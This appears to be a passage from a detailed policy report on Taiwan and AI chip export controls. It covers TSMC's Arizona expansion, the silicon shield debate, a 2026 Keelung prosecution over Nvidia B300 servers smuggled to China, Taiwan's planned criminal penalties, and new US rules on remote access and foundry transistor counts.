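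Legislative approval is uncertain because President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) does not have a majority, and the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party can together outvote it. In February, Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) called this approval the greatest challenge for the deal. Both opposition parties urged caution over the tariffs in November, while the DPP was optimistic, according to 應's *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告* (2026). Rejecting the deal would also be risky because Section 301 sets no upper limit on tariffs, as a scholar warned in 自由時報.

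Article 5.2 therefore did not bind Taiwan in early December 2026. The government had begun to act on it anyway, and Chuang describes the economics ministry's plan to align with the FDPR as a step under the ART. The ministry can add AI chips to the controlled goods list on its own, but the same divided legislature would have to pass an amendment to create new criminal penalties.

### What has moved to the United States and Mexico

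TSMC had one Arizona plant in volume production when the two governments signed the memorandum. The company gave this timetable in January 2026:

| TSMC site in Arizona | Process | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | 4-nanometre | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second plant | 3-nanometre | Building complete, production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third plant | 2-nanometre and its successor A16 | Under construction |
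| Fourth plant | 2-nanometre and A16 | Applying for permits |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Applying for permits |

In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made at the first plant. However, the newest AI processors are moving to 3-nanometre technology, which the plant cannot produce. The plant is also small by TSMC's standards. Its originally planned output was 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, which is about 1.4% of the roughly 17 million wafers TSMC can make each year across all chip generations. Its share of TSMC's advanced production is larger.

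Packaging is further behind. An Nvidia Blackwell die made in Phoenix still had to go to Taiwan in 2025 to be joined to its memory. Amkor broke ground on a $7 billion packaging site near TSMC's plants in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028. Until TSMC or Amkor can package AI chips in bulk in Arizona, a blockade of Taiwan would also stop the supply of AI chips whose dies are made in the United States.

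The announced plans are much larger. By March 2025, TSMC had promised a total of $165 billion for Arizona, including six chip plants and two packaging plants. The January deal called for at least four more chip plants, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics. TSMC has since announced another $100 billion for chip and packaging plants, according to NIST, which is part of the US department that negotiated the deal. A chip plant takes years to build and equip, so little of this money will add to American output before the end of the decade.

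Server assembly has moved faster because it needs much less specialised equipment. Taiwanese companies were building servers in Mexico on a large scale before the deal. Foxconn, the largest of them, said in October 2024 that it was building the world's largest plant for Nvidia's Blackwell servers there. Mexico is close to American customers and has its own trade agreement with the United States.

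Foxconn was already shipping servers from Houston, Texas, in 2025, including machines for Apple. In April 2025, Nvidia announced a larger plan for Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth to build its AI supercomputers, with mass production growing over the following 12 to 15 months. These factories reduce the number of finished servers that leave Taiwan, so Taiwan's customs officers have fewer machines to inspect. They do much less to reduce the need for Taiwanese chips and circuit boards.

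### Taiwan's limit on overseas plants

Taiwan's government does not let TSMC take its newest technology abroad. For years, overseas plants had to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, a rule known as "N-1". In late 2025 officials described a stricter version, "N-2", which requires a gap of two generations. The government enforces the rule by requiring companies to get approval for large investments abroad, and a 2025 amendment to the Statute for Industrial Innovation strengthened its power to refuse on national security grounds.

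The effect of a two-generation rule depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. Its Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, an improved version of the 5-nanometre generation, so it is two generations behind. The second Arizona plant is due to make 3-nanometre chips from 2027, which is one generation behind 2-nanometre and two behind A16, a process TSMC planned to introduce in 2026. If officials treat A16 as a version of 2-nanometre technology, the second plant would break a strict two-generation rule until TSMC introduces the next process, A14, planned for 2028.

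Washington wants much more US production than TSMC's current timetable would bring. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips Americans need. Cheng replied that Taiwan's negotiators had never agreed to this and would not. In January 2026 Lutnick set a new goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, a figure that also appears in Arbiterz's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Pact Unlocks $250 Billion Investment to Expand American Chip Manufacturing*. In February Cheng called that impossible because the industry's network of suppliers and engineers had taken decades to build.

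Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, gave a more modest forecast in January. He expected the United States to have 15% of combined Taiwanese and American capacity for advanced chips (5-nanometre and newer) in 2030, and 20% in 2036. TSMC aims eventually to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona. These figures are compatible because they cover different chips and dates, but all are below 40%.

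### The silicon shield

Taiwanese often call their chip industry the "sacred mountain protecting the country", reflecting a belief that it protects Taiwan from war as well as poverty. The journalist Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* popularised an English name for this idea, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the term in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. In January 2026, Cheng had to assure reporters that the trade deal would not hollow out the industry and was "not supply-chain relocation", Taipei Times reported.

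An attack would probably stop Taiwan's factories, which depend on foreign machines, materials, software and technical support. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the company's plants inoperable. China would then lose chips that its electronics manufacturers need, and the United States and its allies would lose even more. According to the argument, the prospect of these losses should deter Beijing and give Washington and its allies a reason to defend Taiwan.

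The first part is weak because Beijing's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips and is decades older than TSMC, which was founded in 1987. A Chinese leadership willing to accept heavy casualties, sanctions and possibly war with the United States might accept a chip shortage too. Liu himself told the *New York Times* in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause nor prevent a Chinese invasion. The absence of an invasion so far is poor evidence for the shield, because Taiwan's armed forces, the sea and possible American intervention could each explain it.

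Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that US export controls give China less to lose from the destruction of TSMC, because it cannot buy the company's best chips, and that letting China depend on Taiwan would be safer. Chinese companies still buy many ordinary phone and car chips from Taiwan, so some of the deterrent remains. But Thompson's argument poses a serious problem for Taipei, because helping Washington withhold AI chips limits China's computing power and also removes one of China's reasons to leave the factories intact.

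Moving production to Arizona affects the second part of the argument. In March 2025, Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the KMT, accused the government of giving TSMC away as a "protection fee" to Trump. The fear is that Americans will care less about Taiwan once they can make the chips themselves. Kung's forecast suggests that this is some way off, since Taiwan would still have 80% of the two countries' advanced capacity in 2036. However, Arizona would not have to replace all of Taiwan's output to affect an American president's decision about whether to fight. A fifth of that output, with packaging nearby, might cover the armed forces and the most important data centres, while other countries bore most of the shortage.

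Lutnick has concluded the opposite, that the United States could defend Taiwan more easily if it made more of its own chips. A country that lost most of its advanced chips in the first week of a war would be under pressure to settle quickly, and its weapons makers would soon run short. Both effects are plausible, and which would be stronger depends on how a future president weighed them.

The N-2 rule keeps TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan, but it does not limit how many chips the company may make abroad with older ones. An Arizona complex two generations behind Taiwan could still supply most of the chips a US government considered essential.

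## May to October 2026: server smuggling cases and Taiwan's plan for criminal penalties

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people over AI servers sent to China. They allege that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip got through and that customs officers stopped another 56. None was charged with exporting the servers without permission, because unauthorised export of AI chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. In October the economics minister confirmed that the government planned to make it one.

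### One investigation, three rounds of searches

The servers came from Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers and has a branch in Taiwan. On 20 May, investigators searched 12 locations and held three men whom they suspected of forging documents to export Super Micro servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called the operation Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. According to The Straits Times, the prosecutors' announcement did not mention the alleged stopover in Japan or the suspicion that an earlier batch had already reached Hong Kong that way.

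A second round of searches followed on 29 June. *Tech execs held in China chip smuggling case*, by Lin, Yang and Chung, reported that a court then ordered the detention of an executive of Albatron Technology, one of Super Micro's distributors, and two managers from Super Micro's Taiwan branch. In July, after a third round of searches, the court approved the detention of an Nvidia manager, according to Epoch Times Taiwan (2026).

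The August charges came out of the same investigation. 葉 (2026), in *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*, reports three rounds of searches and seven detentions, which matches the three people detained in May, three in June and one in July. The surnames also match, and 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) describes the indictment as the end of a three-month investigation.

Lin and colleagues wrote that the May search found 50 servers with GB300 chips, but the August statement refers to 56 seized servers with B300s. The GB300 combines AI chips of the same generation as the B300 with a conventional Nvidia processor, and Nvidia sells it mainly in full racks. The early reports probably confused the two names.

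Reports also differ on whether prosecutors charged eight people or nine. Taipei Times (2026) explains that eight face charges over the exports and a ninth only over money allegedly taken from Albatron.

### How the servers allegedly got past the checks

Nvidia and Super Micro sell B300 servers only to buyers on an Nvidia whitelist, who must document the end user and may not resell them. The two companies' staff must also inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

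The buyer in this case was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller. Prosecutors allege that the two men who ran it set out in February 2025 to resell servers at a profit and got the company onto the whitelist. They also took control of a company in Japan to use as a stopover, according to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*. That July, after finding a customer, they planned the export. Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers, supposedly for space it would rent in a Taiwanese data centre run by Chief Telecom.

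The data centre did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 such servers. Prosecutors say that the defendants knew this and that the Nvidia manager emailed his superiors to say the checks were complete and ask them to approve the order. He allegedly also hid that Flying Tiger could not afford the servers and that a Chinese company was paying for them. Super Micro then agreed to the sale.

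Super Micro was to deliver the servers in three stages. After the first two servers arrived, the original customer could not pay, and the Albatron executive allegedly found a Chinese buyer instead. The second delivery, of 64 servers, also went to Chinese buyers. During that stage, one Super Micro manager allegedly let a colleague know he had discovered where the servers were going, and the colleague agreed to share the proceeds with him.

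Of the last 64 servers, eight reached Chinese buyers through Japan and Hong Kong. 葉 reports that customs officers noticed irregularities in the paperwork for the other 56 and asked for an export permit for strategic high-tech commodities. AI servers were not on Taiwan's controlled goods list, but unlisted goods can also need a permit if the sale is suspicious. Existing law could therefore stop a shipment once an officer suspected something, but it had not stopped the earlier deliveries, including 16 servers that allegedly went straight from Taiwan to China.

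A site inspection is supposed to catch a false end user, and here even the site's power supply and network connection did not fit the order. The check failed because the person who reported the result was allegedly part of the scheme. Nvidia could reduce that risk by sending inspectors who do not work in sales, or by returning months later to check that the servers are still there. A return visit after the first 66 servers were delivered might have exposed the scheme before the third delivery.

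### The servers in chips and TPP

Prosecutors counted servers. Nvidia's standard B300 server board carries eight chips, so 74 servers would hold 592. Nvidia's specifications for that board work out at about 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second for each chip, which gives

TPP = 13,500 × 4 = 54,000,

or about 11 times the 4,800 threshold for the most tightly controlled class.

ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the number of servers on each route:

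| Route or outcome | Servers | Chips | Total TPP, in millions | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | 400 | 21.6 | 1,360 |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 | 6.9 | 440 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | 64 | 3.5 | 220 |
| Seized in Taiwan | 56 | 448 | 24.2 | 1,530 |
| Whole order | 130 | 1,040 | 56.2 | 3,550 |

The servers that reached China therefore match about 2,000 H100s. This comparison overstates the B300's advantage because its TPP is based on 4-bit numbers, which an H100 cannot use. On 8-bit numbers, a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the 74 servers would equal roughly 1,350 H100s.

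Either figure is small compared with legal imports. By August, ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s under licence, each with the same TPP as an H100. But the January 2026 licensing policy only covers chips up to a TPP of 21,000, so a company in China had no realistic way of getting a B300 legally. Buyers were apparently willing to pay a great deal for one. Prosecutors say the head of Flying Tiger made $21.2 million from the 74 servers. That is about $287,000 a server, or $36,000 a chip.

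Focus Taiwan calls this sum "proceeds", while the Chinese-language reports call it profit. Profit is more likely. In June, Lin and colleagues valued the smuggled hardware at about $22 million. If that figure referred to the 50 servers they mention, each was worth $440,000, and the resellers are unlikely to have sold them for $287,000 each.

### The charges and where the case stands

All eight defendants in the export case face charges of forgery and breach of trust. Prosecutors asked for five years in prison, the legal maximum, for four of them, including the Nvidia manager. They asked for three years for two others and 18 months for another. In the related case, three men allegedly used false invoices to take about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) from Albatron. Prosecutors asked for six years for one of them, a Super Micro manager, and leniency for the other two, who confessed and cooperated.

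The head of Flying Tiger was still at large in August, and prosecutors had not indicted him. Across both parts of the case, they had seized about $457,000 and NT$39 million, together worth roughly $1.7 million, or 8% of what he allegedly gained. The court has yet to test these allegations.

Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the matter. Super Micro told the Associated Press that the arrests of two former employees resulted from its cooperation with investigators. In July it had denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026), although Lin and colleagues had listed the office among the searched sites. Prosecutors accuse neither company and describe both as having "rigorous internal control procedures" that the defendants conspired to get around.

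That description also makes the charges possible. Breach of trust is an offence against an employer or client, so the case depends on the harm that employees and their partners allegedly did to Nvidia and Super Micro by deceiving them. Forgery requires a false document. If the management of a Taiwanese server maker had knowingly sold the same machines to an unlisted company in Shanghai, with accurate papers, the sale would have broken US rules but involved neither breach of trust nor forgery, so a Taiwanese prosecutor would have had little to charge.

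Defendants can also use this gap in court. A manager accused of breach of trust can argue that the employer knew about the sale, did not mind it, or made money on it. These defenses would not matter under a law that forbade the export itself.

### The American case

The largest prosecution over smuggled AI servers is in the United States and also involves Super Micro. On 19 March 2026 a court unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager at its Taiwan branch; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they conspired to divert US-assembled servers to China. US authorities arrested Liaw and Sun. Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, was a fugitive when the department announced the charges. Liaw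 has pleaded not guilty.

Lin and colleagues put the value of the technology in that indictment at more than $2.5 billion. At $440,000 a server, that sum would buy about 5,700 eight-chip servers, or about 45,000 chips, more than 70 times the number that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case. The real number could be quite different, because a server's price depends on its chips and the indictment may cover several models.

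The two cases differ legally as well as in size. American prosecutors could charge the diversion itself, because US export law forbids it. Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges about documents and loyalty, with the diversion as background. The Keelung prosecutors stressed that the men knew the United States strictly regulated the servers, but they could not charge them with breaking the American rule.

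### How many chips smugglers bring into China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips, since successful smugglers leave customs records that look ordinary. The best-known estimate covers only 2024 and comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. It puts the number between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer the number from indirect evidence, including press reports about individual smuggling operations.

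The criminal cases suggest that the bottom of the range is too low. If the American allegations are roughly right, one group tried to divert about 45,000 chips, more than four times the lowest estimate for all smuggling in 2024. But the group may have worked over more than one year, and some of its servers may not have arrived. The 592 chips in the Keelung case are only 0.4% of the median estimate.

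Court cases don't show how much is smuggled in total, because they include only the schemes that investigators found. Taipei Times reported at least seven such cases worldwide by May 2026, some involving servers from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better policing. Taiwan had no cases before May 2026, although Flying Tiger's owners had allegedly begun planning more than a year earlier.

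The 2024 estimate is also a poor guide to 2026. A smuggled B300 has more than three times the TPP of an H100, so the same number of chips now adds far more computing power. But legal H200 sales may have reduced demand for smuggled chips, especially older ones.

### The plan takes shape

The government was already discussing a wider control with Washington when prosecutors detained the first suspects. On 9 June, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering restricting AI chip sales to every customer in China, not only to companies on Taiwan's entity list such as Huawei. A person familiar with the talks said Taiwan would probably set a threshold for processing power, as the United States does, but had not decided how much of the American policy to adopt. The economics ministry confirmed only that the two sides were discussing advanced chips.

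A week later the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told a legislative committee that the ministry had started the legal changes and would finish them as soon as possible. TechNews (2026) reported that he could not settle them alone because they also affected the national security agencies, the science council and the finance ministry, which runs customs. The legislators who raised the matter wanted tighter controls on AI chips for China.

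In July the legislature's legal bureau, which advises its members, argued that controls should apply before a sale, to stop exporters from sending strategic goods through other countries, according to Epoch Times Taiwan. In the Keelung case, Flying Tiger bought its servers in Taiwan, supposedly for use there, and a domestic sale needs no export permit however powerful the machine. Officials had no reason to examine the sale until the servers reached a port, when the owner could split them into batches and describe them as it liked. A control on the sale would have required someone to report to the government in 2025 that a small trading company was buying 130 of the most powerful AI servers on the market.

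Such a rule would also require Taiwanese universities, hospitals and cloud companies to register AI servers that never leave the island. Exempting small orders could avoid this for most of them. Nvidia's own rule uses a threshold of eight servers, but a buyer who knows the threshold can place several smaller orders.

In October, Kung confirmed plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to the controlled goods list and make sending them to China without permission a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, 自由時報 reported. He gave no starting date. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung said some of Taiwan's controls would now align with American ones because of its commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART).

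In August, five years was also the longest sentence prosecutors could seek for breach of trust. The plan would therefore leave the maximum sentence for a typical case unchanged but make a conviction easier to obtain. The maximum fine is about a third of what the head of Flying Tiger allegedly made on a single server, so prison and the confiscation of profits would have to provide most of the deterrent.

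### Questions for the drafters

Besides listing the servers, the ministry must publish a notice making China a restricted area for AI chips and servers, as it already is for some chipmaking equipment. Otherwise, an exporter without a permit would still face only an administrative penalty.

Taiwan could set the threshold by writing the American figures into its own list or by referring to whatever rules Washington has in force. Fixed figures would let companies check their obligations in Taiwanese law and let Taipei decide on each change. But they would no longer match the American figures whenever Washington revised its rules, as it did in 2023 and January 2026, and a smuggler could exploit the difference. A criminal law that refers to a foreign regulation avoids this problem, but it lets officials in another country change what Taiwanese citizens can go to prison for.

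Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, 58 went first to Indonesia or Japan, neither of which is a restricted area. Once servers are on the list, exporters will need a permit to ship them to those countries too, and will have to declare who will use them. Officials will then have a record to check and may catch exporters who falsify the declaration. But to convict an exporter of an unauthorised export to China, prosecutors would probably still have to prove that the exporter knew the servers would go on to China. This should be easier when a Chinese company has paid for the servers, as prosecutors allege in this case, than when a foreign reseller finds a Chinese buyer later.

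Chuang says the ministry's plan to align with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) is meant to keep Taiwan from becoming a gap in the controls. But export permits alone would not cover servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico or Texas. Extending the law to those plants would catch a Taiwanese company that moved suspicious orders abroad. It would otherwise add little, because the US rule already covers those servers and the Mexican and US governments can inspect the factories, while Taiwan's cannot.

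Taiwan would have to decide how to treat sales to China that Washington has licensed. An H200 licensed for a Chinese customer leaves Taiwan as a shipment to the United States, but its final user is Chinese and it would exceed any threshold copied from the American one. Taiwan could accept the US licence as sufficient, but its controls would then loosen automatically if Washington later allowed sales of stronger chips. Or it could judge each sale itself, which would let it block a transaction that the US president had approved. Taipei would be very reluctant to do that while it waits for tariff decisions. An automatic exemption for licensed goods seems more likely, and it would fit the ART, which calls for Taiwan to follow the US controls in force.

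The Foreign Trade Act lets a court fine an employer as well as punish the employee. Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) has already heard such a case against GIGAIPC, a computer maker in the Gigabyte group, over an employee's exports of strategic goods. The court said the company had a duty to set up export checks, train staff and audit compliance. The employee, a sales manager, could approve and ship orders of up to 100 units on her own authority. If a server maker gave its salespeople the same freedom, one of them could ship 100 servers with eight AI chips each, or 800 chips, in a single order without anyone else's approval.

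### The dispute over the plan

Supporters of the plan want to punish smugglers for the export itself. Chris McGuire, a China and AI specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a forum in Taipei in June that chip smuggling was a serious problem in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and that allies needed to match American policies and legal powers. Most of the evidence, witnesses and suspects in a scheme like the one in Keelung are in Taiwan, where American investigators cannot make arrests. The Super Micro case shows the limits of relying on US courts, because Chang is a fugitive.

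Taiwan also has its own reasons to control chip exports, since China's armed forces, which threaten the island, could use smuggled chips. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), Washington spent years telling Taipei that Huawei was helping the People's Liberation Army before President Lai's government reached the same conclusion in 2025. The entity list works only for the buyers it names, so a general control would also protect Taiwan against military buyers that no government has yet identified.

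Businesses object mainly to the cost and liability. Shares in Asustek fell by as much as 4.4% and in Gigabyte by 3.2% on the morning after Bloomberg's June report. Both companies sell branded servers, often through distributors, so they know less about their final customers than contract manufacturers do. The share price falls are weak evidence of the eventual cost, but they suggest which companies investors expected to bear it.

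AI hardware is also a large part of what Taiwan sells. Taiwan exported $78.5 billion of goods in May 2026, its second-highest monthly total on record, partly because of AI demand, according to Newtalk. Nearly all AI servers go to countries other than China, but each shipment would need a permit once the goods were on the list. Large manufacturers should be able to meet this requirement, because companies with approved compliance programmes can get long-lasting permits. Small distributors, which most need checking, are more likely to face delays.

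Exporters can object, with some justification, that US rules already forbid these sales and that a second set of rules will add paperwork without stopping anyone prepared to forge documents. Flying Tiger's owners allegedly lied to Nvidia and Super Micro, and they would presumably have lied on a permit application too. But that application would have gone to officials who earned nothing from the sale, and a request for a permit did stop the last 56 servers.

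The legislature's opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, have more influence over the ART than over this plan, because the ministry can change its list without them. They could still ask why Taiwan should carry out its side of an agreement that neither parliament nor a US tariff decision has yet secured. Once the controls take effect, Taipei will have given up something it might have traded for better terms. The government's best answer is that the controls serve Taiwan's own security and that delay is also risky. The US Trade Representative has named a 25% tariff as the alternative if Taiwan's commitments prove unsatisfactory, and another smuggling case would weaken Taiwan's position in the talks.

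### How Beijing might respond

Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and strongly opposes the American chip controls, so it would have two reasons to object if Taiwan copied them. After Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, Beijing first criticised Lai's party harshly, then in July banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations, most of them in defence and aerospace. It presented the ban as a response to support for Taiwanese independence and did not link it to the chip listings.

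Taiwanese companies with factories or customers in China have more to lose than defence contractors. Since 2021, Chinese law has allowed a Chinese company to sue organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions against it, and Beijing issued further rules against foreign sanctions in April 2026. A Taiwanese server maker that refused a Chinese order could in principle face a lawsuit, an investigation of its Chinese plants or restrictions on its business there. The more openly Taiwan's controls copy American ones, the more easily Beijing can describe a company that obeys them as enforcing foreign sanctions.

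These companies already run that risk, because they must refuse the same orders under US law. A Taiwanese ban might help them a little, since a company could tell its Chinese customers that its own government left it no choice, and more of the anger would then fall on Taipei.

China's dependence on Taiwan also limits how severely it can retaliate. Chinese electronics manufacturers still buy ordinary chips from Taiwanese foundries, and Taiwanese-owned factories employ many people in China. If Beijing retaliated severely against those companies, it would hurt Chinese industry to punish Taiwan for banning sales that were already illegal under US law. Pressure on one or two companies would do China much less harm and would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary tax or safety inspection.

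## November and December 2026: new US licence rules and a review of shipments in Taiwan

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force a rule aimed at Chinese companies that get American AI computing power outside China by buying chips through Southeast Asia or renting them in foreign data centres. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use Taiwan's foundries. Within three weeks Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to four countries and was re-checking some shipments in Taiwan.

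BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which companies must obey while the agency collects comments and considers changes. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS published the rule but did not write it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council did. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI, following an executive order.)

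*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal at Nvidia. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since lawyers had expected controls on remote access for some time.

### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

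Exporters do not need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided they report the shipments. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building there would need one for the same servers.

Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in these countries already needed a licence under the 2023 rules. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026 because its retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November requirement covers buyers who hide a Chinese connection or resell the chips later. An exporter previously needed a licence for such a sale only if it knew about the Chinese customer, but it must now apply for one regardless of what it knows, and BIS can examine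 the buyer before the chips leave the factory.

### Computing power rented from abroad

In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule gets around that opinion by regulating the chip instead of the rental. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it or transfer it within a country if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that gives certain customers a "significant" amount of computing power. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers foreign data centres everywhere, including in Taiwan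 and Japan. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, added up across the chips. For the H100 that gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips.

For Rubin, Nvidia's current processor, it gives

12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = 86 chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Approximate hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers with eight chips each |
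| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 servers with eight chips each |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | One rack of 72 and part of a second |

This is a small amount of hardware for a commercial data centre. The 86 Rubin processors would fill about 0.2% of a 100-megawatt site. The 74 B300 servers in the Keelung smuggling case would be 2.7 times the threshold if a foreign data centre rented them all to Chinese companies.

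TPP measures speed, so on its face the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese customer could rent 700 H100s for a year without exceeding it, while another that rented 800 for a week would exceed it.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among connected buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. Those chips could not exchange results quickly enough to train one large model well. They would work much better for answering users' questions, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

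The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and rents 800 of them to a Shanghai company in 2027. The operator would need a licence for the rental, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 29 days after the comment period closes, so operators who think the threshold is too low, or that the method of adding up is unclear, will probably have to comply before BIS answers their comments.

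BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, because it considers them less of a threat. Online shops and social media companies therefore don't need a licence for much of their ordinary work. The exemption also creates a problem for data centre operators, because the same chips can train a language model and operators may have to rely on the customer to tell them what is running.

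### Fewer ways for a foundry to clear a customer's chip

The January 2025 foundry rule let a foundry clear an advanced chip from a designer that BIS had neither approved nor authorised, if the foundry could show that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Either the foundry packaged the chip and counted the transistors itself, or an approved packaging company confirmed the count.

Under the November rule, chip designers can no longer rely on either transistor count if they are located in, or their ultimate parent is headquartered in, China, Russia, another country of concern or one of the five newly added countries, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026).

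For example, a Chinese company might order a camera processor with 20 billion transistors from TSMC, made on a 7-nanometre process. Before 19 November, TSMC could package the chip, count the transistors and deliver it without a US licence. TSMC now needs a licence, although the chip has a quarter of the H100's transistors and may be useless for AI training. A Chinese designer cannot apply for approval.

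TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they would pause shipments of some processors while they applied for licences, according to DIGITIMES's *美國商務部禁令生效 台積電、三星同步暫停對中客戶出貨部分晶片* (2026). Some of their Chinese business had evidently relied on the transistor counts. The change affects chips designed in China more than phones or cars made there. A Chinese phone company can still buy a processor from MediaTek, an approved Taiwanese designer, and the presumption does not cover chips made with processes older than 16 nanometres.

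The inclusion of Southeast Asian designers follows months of pressure from Congress. In June, senators from both parties urged the administration to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, TechNews reported. According to ETNews, BIS wants to prevent a scheme in which a Chinese investor sets up a company in Southeast Asia, splits an AI design into chips below the transistor limit and orders them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea.

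A genuine Singaporean chip designer now needs approval from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or its foundry may need a licence. Few companies have that approval, although BIS estimated in April 2026 that a longer application period would add about 20 companies to the original 33.

The rule also settles much of the legal doubt about the 2025 foundry rule. BIS has formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the worldwide licence requirement on which the foundry rule depended. But it has restored the older requirements for China and other countries of concern and added the five new countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, which had worried Senator Warren. A front company in Japan or Taiwan could still use the transistor counts if it hid its Chinese parent.

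The change makes approved status less valuable to Taiwanese packaging companies such as ASE and Powertech. They can still package chips for Chinese and Southeast Asian designers, but vouching for the transistor count no longer removes the need for a licence. Taiwanese analysts expected little real effect on TSMC, ASE and other leading companies, according to SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* (2026). That early judgement was plausible for TSMC, given the queue for its advanced packaging. Companies that design custom AI chips, including Broadcom and MediaTek, were already looking at TSMC capacity that Nvidia might give up, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA東協出口陷不確定性 ASIC陣營目光鎖定「台積產能」* (2026).

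### Nvidia stops shipments to Southeast Asia

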